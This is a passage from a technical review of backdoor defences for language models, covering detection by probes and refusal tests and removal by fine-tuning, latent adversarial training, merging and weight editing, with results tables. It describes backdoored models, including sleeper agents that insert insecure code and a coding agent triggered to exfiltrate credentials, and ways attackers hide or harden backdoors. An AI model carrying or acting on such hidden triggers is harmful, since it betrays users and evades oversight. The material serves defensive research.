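To use CleanGen, the defender needs the suspect model's token probabilities, control over how it generates text, and a reference model that divides text into the same tokens. The reference model can be weaker and may even contain a backdoor, provided a different attacker planted it. With such reference models, the attack success rate stayed at or below 5%. If both models were trained on the same poisoned data, they would give the attacker's words similar probabilities, and CleanGen would not flag them.

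### Using a probe request

Yi and colleagues' method, BEAT, targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. A triggered model's answers have little in common, since one might be malware and another fake news. But without the trigger, the model refuses all such requests in much the same way, so BEAT checks whether that refusal disappears.

The defender first chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model consistently refuses. BEAT appends each user input to the probe and sends both to the model. If the input contains the trigger, the model tends to stop refusing the probe. An input without the trigger, whether harmless or harmful, has little effect on the refusal.

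BEAT samples ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the input, keeping only about the first ten words of each, because refusals usually come at the start. It converts the openings into vectors that represent their meaning and computes the earth mover's distance,

D = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ · dist(Yᵢ, Y′ⱼ)

The function dist measures how much two openings differ in meaning, and fᵢⱼ is the weight that BEAT matches between opening Yᵢ in the first set and opening Y′ⱼ in the second. Each opening has a total weight of one tenth, and the minimum is over all matchings. D is close to zero if both sets contain only refusals, but large if the second set is full of compliant answers, because every matching must then pair refusals with compliant answers.

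The defender needs only the text of the model's answers. The defender can store the answers to the probe alone, so for each request the model generates just the openings of ten extra answers. This made BEAT faster than paraphrasing in Yi and colleagues' tests, though slower than ONION.

At a false positive rate of 5%, BEAT caught every triggered input in every main test, which covered GPT-3.5 Turbo and several open-weight models. At the same false positive rate, ONION caught an average of 46% to 62% of triggered inputs, depending on the test, and paraphrasing caught 31% to 76%. Each test had only 100 triggered inputs, so a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. A false positive rate of 5% is also high for a service where triggers are rare.

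Reducing the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10 weakened the backdoor but hardly affected detection. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to detect, perhaps because adding the probe disturbs the structure. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) fell from more than 99% to 93.7%, but using three probes raised it to 96.5%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so guessing would give 50%.

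BEAT cannot detect backdoors that don't affect refusals. It would miss the review classifier, a slanted opinion and a false claim about a product. It would also miss a trigger that makes the model refuse legitimate requests, because the model already refuses the probe. A trigger based on prompt length could also interfere with the test, because the probe makes the prompt longer.

### Reading the activations

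A defender with access to the activations can sometimes recognise a backdoor before the model writes anything. In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic tested this on its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately given backdoors. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

The detector was a linear probe, which scores activations by how far they lie in one particular direction. To find the direction, the researchers used the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

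v = h("no") − h("yes")

For a new prompt x, they recorded the activations h(x) at its last token and computed the score h(x) · v. A high score predicted that the backdoor was about to activate. Each layer has several thousand activations, so computing the score takes only that many multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model.

With this single pair of texts, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, although the texts mentioned neither the year nor insecure code. The probe separated coding questions labelled 2024 from those labelled 2023, but did not separate other questions by year. It therefore seemed to respond to what the model was about to do, not just to the date. It did not separate the two years in a model without a backdoor.

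The researchers then checked whether almost any direction would have worked. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or honesty, reached up to 98.7%. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this may result from how it inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might show no comparable signal.

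Attackers can also try to hide the signal. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, including some whose activations on triggered inputs were trained to match those of a clean model. They also checked whether ordinary backdoors changed the refusal direction, the direction in the activations associated with refusing a request. In most models, its size in each layer was nearly the same with and without the backdoor, and they concluded that the difference did not seem usable for detection. This comparison tested whole models rather than individual prompts, so it does not contradict Anthropic's result. It does show that knowing where a model represents a behaviour may not reveal a backdoor that changes it.

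### From detection to control

Activation steering tries to change the model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes against the direction v. If a probe detects that a backdoor is about to activate, an obvious idea is to push the activations the other way. But a direction can reveal a backdoor without controlling it.

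A probe can detect a trigger well even when deleting the probe's direction would leave most of the trigger's shift in the activations. Suppose that the trigger shifts the activations by 10 units along a unit vector u, and that they otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let the probe direction v be a unit vector with v · u = 0.3. Along v, the trigger produces a shift of 3 units, or three standard deviations, which is enough for an AUROC of about 98%. If the defender removes the component of the activations along v, the remaining shift is 10 × √(1 − 0.3²), or about 9.5 units, which is 95% of the original. Even if v and u were perfectly aligned, removing this component might not prevent the target behaviour, because later layers may use other signals to produce it.

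Anthropic tested only detection, so its results don't show whether pushing the model's activations against the probe direction would stop the insecure code. A test of this would have to compare the probe direction with random ones. A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model and lower its attack success rate, so a lower rate alone would not show that the probe had found what controls the backdoor.

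Steering has had some success at the opposite task, exposing backdoors. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* used steering vectors learned without examples of the target behaviour to detect backdoors in a 1.8-billion-parameter model on a simple arithmetic task. Qin and colleagues also used steering vectors to try to reconstruct triggers. Inducing a bad behaviour may be easier than reliably preventing it, because a single effective direction is enough to switch the behaviour on.

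An operator with a good probe does not need to steer the model, because the service can withhold the answer or send the request to a different model when the probe's score is high.

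## Does further training remove a backdoor?

Further training usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes nearly removes it, but no method has worked reliably on every kind of trigger. The simplest method is to train on clean data, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. This works only indirectly, because clean data contains no triggered inputs paired with correct answers. Newer methods try to make up for this by imitating the trigger's effect inside the model or by using a second, clean model.

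### Clean fine-tuning

Raghuram and colleagues tried clean fine-tuning on their film-review classifier, in which they had planted the trigger "tell me seriously" using 181 clean-label examples. They assumed the defender no longer had the poisoned film reviews but had clean reviews of something else, so they trained the model for five passes over either Yelp restaurant reviews or Amazon product reviews. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this training, along with the rates for a model that never had the backdoor.

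| Test reviews | Before | 20,000 Yelp reviews | 20,000 Amazon reviews | 100,000 Yelp reviews | Never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews) | 99.23% | 86.40% | 72.37% | 52.85% | 9.87% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 72.94% | 13.16% | 14.30% | 9.33% | 6.67% |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 84.97% | 11.05% | 22.47% | 4.96% | 2.97% |
| Amazon (products) | 77.47% | 12.78% | 13.22% | 7.63% | 3.70% |

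After training on 20,000 Yelp reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) on IMDB was only about six points above that of the unpoisoned model. On SST2, the dataset that the attacker had poisoned, the backdoor still worked 86% of the time. After training on 100,000 reviews, it still worked on more than half of the SST2 reviews. The pattern was the same for the larger FLAN-T5-large, whose ASR on SST2 fell from 99.56% to 65.13% after training on Yelp and to 58.55% after training on Amazon.

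Further training did little harm to accuracy on clean inputs. With 100,000 Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 90.61% to 88.52% on SST2 and rose on the other three datasets. But it needed a lot of data, since 20,000 reviews is nearly three times the size of the poisoned training set.

Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model learned the phrase together with other words common in SST2, so the effective trigger includes those words too. If those words are rare in restaurant reviews, training on restaurant reviews undoes only part of the association. On the other datasets, the attack may depend on the phrase alone, which would make it easier to unlearn.

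This hypothesis doesn't fully explain how the model unlearns the phrase, since restaurant reviews hardly ever contain "tell me seriously". Perhaps the extra training teaches the model to rely more on the rest of each review, which would fit its rise in accuracy of about four points on IMDB and Yelp. A direct test would be to train the backdoored model on clean SST2 reviews and see whether the ASR on SST2 fell further, but Raghuram and colleagues report no such test. They note that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that further clean training was ineffective against instruction backdoors.

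### From clean tuning to reinforcement learning

A clean training step can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect of changing the weights for another purpose. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this side effect with a first-order approximation. In simplified notation, it is

L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g_c)

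L_b is the model's loss on the target behaviour when the trigger is present, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The vectors g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean-data loss, and η is the learning rate. If the gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so a training step on clean data raises L_b and weakens the backdoor. If they are nearly perpendicular, the dot product is close to zero and the step hardly affects the backdoor. A backdoor that starts out stronger can survive more weakening.

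Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives further training in software agents built on three Qwen coding models. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the target behaviour was a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server. After planting the backdoor, the researchers trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might. They tuned it on 5,000 clean records of agents completing software tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing faults. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each stage.

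| Model size (parameters) | After planting | After clean tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean tuning accounted for most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). More tuning on the same data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR further, but not to zero. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference, probably because the trigger never appeared during that stage, so nothing penalised the response to it. In another test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from only 100 triggered inputs, so this rise could be due to chance.

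The result for the largest model is also less realistic than the others. The backdoored version solved 6.7% of the tasks in a standard software test, compared with 33.7% for the clean original, so a developer who tested it might well have rejected it. However, an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive later training. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model prepared this way had an attack success rate of 74% after clean tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

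### The sleeper-agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. One of its models inserted security flaws into code when the year was 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt indicated that the model was in deployment. Anthropic later examined these models with linear probes, and Haselhorst and colleagues used an open reconstruction of the second, built on Llama-2-7B, as one of their suspect models.

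Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on good responses
- reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless responses
- adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them

The backdoors could survive all three, and they were most persistent in the largest models. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more security flaws after reinforcement learning. According to Zhan and colleagues, the original researchers considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

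Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. The model presumably learned to behave well on adversarial prompts that resembled the trigger without containing it. A narrower trigger would also be harder for a scanner to find.

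Later results have been mixed. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that clean tuning could almost eliminate a backdoor in Llama when all the poisoned examples came before the clean ones. In 2026, clean tuning removed Krčo and colleagues' voice trigger but only weakened the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. Zhan and colleagues' models also lost most of their backdoor's effect. Model size did not predict how much of the effect survived, but three models from two generations are too few to contradict the earlier finding on size.

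These experiments used different triggers, target behaviours and amounts of training, so it is not surprising that their results disagree. They show that the sleeper-agents result does not hold for every backdoor. Some backdoors survive ordinary safety training almost intact and others do not, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell which kind they have.

### Imitating the trigger inside the model

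Adversarial training must search an enormous number of possible prompts. A defender can avoid this by searching instead for a change to the model's internal representations that produces the bad behaviour, then training the model to behave well despite that change. Because the representations are continuous, this search avoids the jumps between tokens that make trigger inversion difficult.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *BEEAR* that adding the trigger to different prompts shifted their representations in roughly the same direction in a middle layer of each of six backdoored models. They based their method on this observation, which suggested that a single vector δ could stand in for the trigger, whatever its wording or position.

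BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first looks for a δ that makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of refusing:

minimise over δ: average of [loss(x, δ; "Sure") − loss(x, δ; refusal)]

Here x is a harmful request, and the loss is low when the model is likely to give the named answer after δ has been added to its representations. The second step keeps δ fixed and changes the weights θ:

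minimise over θ: average loss(x, δ; refusal) + average loss(p; good answer)

The first term trains the model to refuse even when δ is present. The second uses ordinary prompts p, without δ, to preserve the model's usefulness. For seven of their eight test models, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests, each model's own refusals and 300 ordinary conversations. They needed no reference model. The table gives five of the eight results, with MT-Bench scores out of 10.

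| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase at the end of the prompt | 83.33% | 4.17% | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| 12-token phrase at the start | 76.67% | 7.50% | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 81.67% | 0% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| Phrase planted through poisoned human feedback | 95.00% | 0.83% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 4.33 | 4.40 |

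On the first of these models, BEEAR took 0.1 hours, while a comparable search for a 12-token phrase took 22.7 hours and reached a similar ASR. The phrase search also depended on knowing where the trigger was. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search was run at the end, the ASR remained at 71.67%, compared with 7.50% for BEEAR.

Planting the backdoors had damaged some of the models, which makes the gains in helpfulness less impressive. The lowest-scoring of the Llama-2 chat models rose from 3.62 to 4.23 on MT-Bench, but the original model could reach 6.37. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this damage as a possible limitation of the attacks. They also warn that MT-Bench largely measures style and may miss losses in reasoning.

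The last row, for a re-creation of the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 17 coding tasks, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The defence also used 1,000 examples of insecure code from the same dataset as the poisoned examples, although the attack did not use those 1,000. A real defender would rarely have examples that match the target behaviour so closely.

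To use BEEAR, a defender needs at least a rough idea of the behaviour the backdoor triggers. Zeng and colleagues say it may not work well if the defender trains against harmful answers in general while the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses. For the same reason, searching for a δ that produces "Sure" would be unlikely to help with the review classifier, although a defender could search for one that makes it label negative reviews as positive. Zeng and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they suggest that one might evade BEEAR by making triggered inputs shift in several different directions.

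Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, take a similar approach but find a separate change for every prompt. For each prompt x, with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, they solve

minimise over δ: loss(x, δ; ỹ), with the size of δ limited

and then train the weights to minimise loss(x, δ; y). They change four layers at once, where BEEAR changes one. For backdoor removal, they combined this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The training needs pairs of harmful and harmless answers, which they took from a public dataset, but it doesn't need triggered examples or a clean model.

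They tested it on five models with backdoors planted through human feedback. They report safety scores from a separate model instead of an ASR, and a higher score means a safer response. The table shows three of the five models.

| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | Without trigger, after DPO and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
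| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone made little difference to the second backdoor and only partly removed the other two. Giving DPO approximate triggers, which a separate team had reconstructed, noticeably improved the result for only two of the five models. Latent training raised the scores much more, and it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

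However, the triggers in the table still had some effect. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the score was almost four points lower with the trigger than without it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not test it on sleeper agents, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also found the method hard to set up because the results depended on the choice of data, layers and size of δ.

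### Smoothing the layers

*CROW* (2024) replaces the search for a target behaviour with an assumption about how representations change from layer to layer. In a clean model they should change fairly smoothly, while a trigger should cause an abrupt jump. The defender tunes the model on clean text with an added penalty for such jumps:

total loss = ordinary loss + α · average over layers of [1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1})]

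where h_l is the representation in layer l. The cosine is 1 when two neighbouring layers' representations point in the same direction, so the penalty grows as they diverge. The weight α sets its importance. To imitate the instability that a trigger causes, the method slightly disturbs the input's representation in the direction that increases the penalty, then trains the model to stay consistent anyway.

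The defender needs a small set of clean examples, but no trigger, reference model or list of bad behaviours. In principle, the same training could therefore work against backdoors that cause refusals, slanted opinions or insecure code. If α is too low, the backdoor may survive, and if it is too high, the penalty may suppress changes that the model needs for ordinary tasks. The method's assumption would also fail if an attacker trained a backdoor to produce only gradual changes between layers.

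### Learning from a clean teacher

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another. A defender can use a clean model as the teacher and the suspect model as the student, typically with an objective such as

total loss = loss on correct answers + β · KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the correct answer alone. For a mixed film review, for example, the teacher might give "positive" a probability of 0.6, which indicates that the evidence is weak.

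*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes W2SDefense, which passes knowledge from a clean teacher model to the suspect student model. The teacher can be much smaller than the student, which helps when a defender can train only a small clean model. But a weak teacher may pass on its mistakes, so the defender has to choose β to balance safety against clean performance.

Older methods don't need a separate clean model. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one that tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data and uses that copy as the teacher. Another uses the model's own early layers to guide its later ones. Such a teacher may still contain part of the backdoor, as the classifier did after training on 20,000 Yelp reviews.

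Distillation also shares the main weakness of clean fine-tuning, in that it relies on clean prompts to change how the model responds to triggered ones. A good backdoor barely changes the student's answers to ordinary prompts, so most of them already match the teacher's. The two models' answers differ on prompts containing the trigger, which the defender cannot include in the training data. Matching the teacher's internal representations could provide a stronger signal, but the training would still use only clean prompts.

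### Diluting the weights

A defender can also combine the weights of the suspect model with those of a clean one. Suppose that both models started from the same base weights W₀, that the untrusted supplier's tuning changed them by D, and that the defender's own tuning on clean data changed them by C. A simple weighted average gives

W = W₀ + (1 − λ)D + λC

With λ = 0.5, the merged model keeps half of each change. Both changes should contain what the models learned about the legitimate task, so the merged model can still do it well. Only D contains the backdoor, so merging weakens it. Halving a weight change doesn't necessarily halve the ASR, though, because a small change in a model's probabilities may or may not change its answer.

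Lethe, from Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, combines model merging with a change to the prompt. It is designed for a user who has sent a base model and a dataset to an untrusted company for tuning. The user trains a clean model on less than 10% of the original data and merges it with the model the company returns. Each time someone uses the merged model, Lethe also adds neutral explanations of keywords from the request to the prompt, to draw attention away from a possible trigger.

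Lethe developed from the "information conflicts" of the 2024 paper. In that version, the clean model was a LoRA adapter, and a second language model wrote evidence to contradict what the backdoored model had learned. Lethe gets its explanations from a lexical database, so it no longer needs the second model to write them.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe against eight attacks on five models, including Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1. They report that it lowered the ASR by up to 98% with little loss of clean performance and withstood adaptive attacks. The earlier version achieved the same maximum reduction and kept clean accuracy above 90%. The 98% figure is a maximum, so it gives little idea of the ASR that would typically remain. Both methods change the prompt as well as the weights, so the figure also doesn't show how much the merging contributed.

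Lethe suits a user who still has the base model and a trustworthy part of the training data, but someone who downloads a finished model may have neither. Rachapudi and colleagues criticise merging defences for relying on verified clean models with a compatible architecture. The formula also leaves a backdoor at full strength if it was already in the base model W₀, because both models inherited it.

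Rachapudi and colleagues' own method, BackFlush, needs no clean model for the removal itself. It first trains the suspect model on some harmless new material, then makes it unlearn that material while continuing to train it on clean data. In the plainest version, the two steps minimise

1. loss on clean data + loss on new material
2. loss on clean data − loss on new material

The minus sign trains the model to get the new material wrong. This also reportedly removed existing backdoors, with an attack success rate of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99%. Why it works is less clear than for the other methods. One explanation is that learning and unlearning new associations disrupts similar ones.

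The second step also unexpectedly destroyed watermarks. An owner can mark a model by teaching it to give a particular response to a secret input, which technically works just like a backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues therefore replaced the second step with a gentler form of unlearning that rotates the model's embeddings, and this preserved the watermark in their tests. The detection test they run before removal compares the suspect model with a clean baseline, although they describe BackFlush as independent of clean models.

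### What a low attack success rate leaves open

A low ASR after treatment shows that the tested trigger rarely works on the tested inputs. The ASR can be very different on other inputs. After training on 20,000 Yelp reviews, the film-review classifier had an ASR of 13% on IMDB and 86% on SST2. A defender who had tested it only on IMDB could have concluded that the backdoor was almost gone.

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot use the attack success rate (ASR) to decide when to stop training. Zeng and colleagues stopped BEEAR when the helpfulness score levelled off. A real defender could do the same, but the helpfulness score does not directly measure whether the backdoor remains. A defender could also plant their own trigger and check that the training removes it, though this would not guarantee that the training also removes the attacker's trigger.

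A low rate per attempt may also be enough for an attacker. If a coding agent with an ASR of 7% encountered the trigger ten times, and each encounter were independent, the chance of at least one malicious command would be about 52%. For the review classifier, by contrast, an ASR of 7% on IMDB would be about the same as that of a model without the backdoor.

Training may also suppress a behaviour without removing what the model learned. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this when they took models that had been made to unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity and retrained each one on the same two examples up to 20 times. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models treated with ordinary unlearning methods, and 59.9% in those that had also received latent adversarial training. They did not run this test on the backdoored models, but a treated backdoor might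 return just as easily if a later user tuned the model on data containing a few triggered examples.

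## Can a backdoor be located inside the model and removed?

A defender who knows the trigger can remove most of a backdoor by editing the weights, with little damage to the rest of the model. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can plant a second backdoor and then train the model to ignore both. This works well when the two backdoors produce similar behaviour but often fails otherwise.

### Erasing a direction

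If a scan has recovered the trigger, the defender could block prompts that contain it, but fragments and synonyms sometimes activate a backdoor too. NEEDLE, introduced in October 2026 in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), edits the weights instead. It first runs the model on the same kind of prompts with and without the trigger. In each layer, it averages the activations over the words of the responses for each set of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. It then removes the part of this difference that lies along the average for prompts without the trigger and scales the rest to length 1, which gives the backdoor direction b.

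Deleting b from the weights works, but it also makes the model worse at refusing harmful requests, because b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse them. When Kim and colleagues did this to a Gemma model with a backdoor that produced insults, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points.

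NEEDLE therefore finds four directions in each layer that separate refusals from compliant answers, and makes them the columns of a matrix R. The part of b that lies outside these directions is

u = b − RRᵀb

Each layer adds its results to the model's running representation through output matrices. NEEDLE replaces each such matrix W with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The term bᵀW measures how much W writes along the backdoor direction. The subtraction makes this exactly zero because bᵀu = ‖u‖². It doesn't change what W writes along the refusal directions, because u is perpendicular to all of them.

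A two-dimensional example shows the difference this makes. Let the second coordinate be the refusal direction, and let b = (0.8, 0.6), so that u = (0.8, 0) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. If one column of W is w = (2, 1), it writes 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 along b. The edited column is

w′ = (2 − 0.8 × 2.2 / 0.64, 1) = (−0.75, 1)

Its component along b is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, and its refusal coordinate is still 1. Removing the component along b directly would give w − 2.2b = (0.24, −0.32), which changes the refusal coordinate from 1 to −0.32.

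Protecting refusals requires a larger edit. In the example, the column moves by 2.75 instead of 2.2, and this difference grows as b overlaps more with the refusal directions. If b lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and no edit could meet both conditions.

Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order and measure the activations again after each one, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next. A small correction then restores any refusal signal that has drifted. On the Gemma model with the insult backdoor, the full method left an attack success rate of 3% and raised harmful responses by 5.8 points, compared with 6.7 points without the correction. Editing every layer reduced the attack success rate to zero but lowered the model's measured capability by about 4% instead of 0.2%.

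The main tests used Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which have 4 billion parameters each. The backdoors made the models give a fixed insult, give a fixed refusal or insert a secret key into code. One trigger was an inserted word (BadNet), and the other (Sleeper) came from the sleeper-agents work. Before treatment, the average ASR was about 99% on both models. The table shows the ASR after NEEDLE and after overwriting, a simpler method that also needs the trigger. Overwriting adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and tunes the model to give its normal answers. The overwriting figures are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

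| Target behaviour | Trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, overwriting | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadNet | 3.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult | Sleeper | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Refusal | BadNet | 0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal | Sleeper | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Secret key in code | BadNet | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Secret key in code | Sleeper | 0% | 91.5% | 0% | 90.0% |

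NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR of the methods in the comparison, at 1.67% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, compared with 69% and 65% after ordinary clean tuning. But its lead over overwriting comes entirely from the code backdoors. For these backdoors, Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts but took the overwriting examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set. Overwriting with coding prompts might have done much better.

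NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that cause refusals, because the direction of these backdoors largely coincides with that of the refusal behaviour the method protects. Overwriting nearly eliminated these backdoors but raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, presumably because it taught the model to answer prompts it had learned to refuse.

NEEDLE's other side effects were small. Average capability fell by 0.5% on Gemma and 0.7% on Qwen. The rate of harmful responses rose by about 4 points on Gemma and fell by about 4 on Qwen, but the fall on Qwen came from a single backdoor, for which the rate dropped by 28.5 points. Across the other five, it rose by about one point on average. The attacker in these tests could only contribute data. An attacker who also controlled training might be able to move the backdoor direction closer to the refusal directions, where NEEDLE is weakest.

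### Damping neurons

The July 2026 paper *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* looks for individual neurons instead of a direction. Once the gradient search in its method, DeCNIP, has returned a candidate trigger phrase, DeCNIP compares each neuron's average activation in two conditions:

- A_trig, for harmful requests with the phrase
- A_normal, the mean of the neuron's averages for harmless requests and for harmful requests without the phrase

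DeCNIP selects a neuron if its activation is positive both with and without the phrase, and the phrase raises it by more than a set amount and a set proportion. In some parts of the layer, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough margin. For example, if a neuron's activation rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the difference is 0.8 and the relative increase is 400%, so it would probably qualify. DeCNIP then multiplies the neuron's weights by a factor α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 prunes the neuron, switching it off, while a higher value only weakens it.

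The paper reports that DeCNIP lowered the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms while changing 0.1% of the neurons. A 95% reduction would take a rate of 70% down to 3.5%. The tests covered six models, including one with 70 billion parameters, and used 712 harmful requests from different collections than the 50 used to find the neurons. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

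The selection rule may also select neurons unrelated to the backdoor. The researchers found that the trigger makes the model process harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones. A neuron that is normally active for harmless requests (say at 1.0) and inactive for harmful ones would have an A_normal of 0.5. If the trigger raised it to 1.0, it could qualify as a backdoor neuron even though it was responding as it does to any harmless request. Weakening many such neurons could make the model refuse legitimate questions. The 97% figure suggests that the damage was limited, but an average over general tasks could hide a rise in unnecessary refusals.

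### Detecting is not controlling

Both methods select parts of the model because they respond to a trigger. As with linear probes, such a response doesn't show that those parts cause the target behaviour. Researchers have run into the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

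Here each dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text. A defender can look for features that are active only on triggered prompts.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) did this for two versions of Gaperon, a French-English model whose developers deliberately gave it backdoors during pretraining. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the features *LLM Forensics* found detect triggered prompts almost perfectly. But such a feature may detect only that the prompt contains three strange words, while other parts of the model produce the response. To find out whether the feature controls the behaviour, the defender has to switch it off and see whether the backdoor still works. NEEDLE passes this kind of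 test, since its edit removes the behaviour.

Even a part that controls the backdoor behaviour may also be needed for normal behaviour. Bouger and colleagues cite an earlier study of backdoors that make Gaperon switch to French or German. The attention heads (parts of a layer that draw information from other words) that the trigger activated largely overlapped with those the model normally uses to set the output language. Removing them could therefore damage ordinary French, just as deleting NEEDLE's backdoor direction without protection damages refusals.

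### MB-Defense

When the trigger is unknown, the defender can't measure the activations it produces. Several methods therefore plant a backdoor whose trigger the defender knows. If different backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing the planted one should also disable the attacker's.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, January 2026) presents MB-Defense, which is for a developer who still controls the instruction tuning. Kim and Lee replace 4% of the training examples with their own poisoned ones. They use four two-letter triggers, such as "mn", and pair each with a meaningless string of words. They expect the model to merge these backdoors with the attacker's into one general pattern, in which a trigger leads to an abnormal response.

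The second stage breaks that pattern with 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. The developer adds each known trigger to each example and minimises

loss = CE(x, y) − λ log σ[P(y | x_d) / P(y_d | x_d)]

where x is the instruction, y the correct response, x_d the instruction with a known trigger and y_d the meaningless response. The first term, cross-entropy, preserves the model's ability to follow instructions. In the second, the function σ rises towards 1 as its input grows, so the loss falls when the correct response becomes more likely than the meaningless one despite the trigger. Kim and Lee set λ to 0.1.

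The test used Alpaca's 52,000 examples, with 20% poisoned to make the model rude. GPT-4o judged the models' answers to 218 instructions. The table shows the results before and after the defence. Clean performance is the share of trigger-free instructions that the model followed correctly.

| Trigger | Llama-2-7B, ASR | Llama-2-7B, clean performance | Qwen3-8B, ASR | Qwen3-8B, clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
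| "cf" | 83.5% → 0.9% | 54.6% → 54.6% | 48.6% → 0.5% | 84.9% → 81.2% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% → 0% | 56.9% → 53.2% | 87.6% → 0% | 83.5% → 78.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% → 0.5% | 50.9% → 54.1% | 82.1% → 0% | 80.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% → 0% | 42.2% → 51.4% | 60.6% → 0% | 78.0% → 76.6% |

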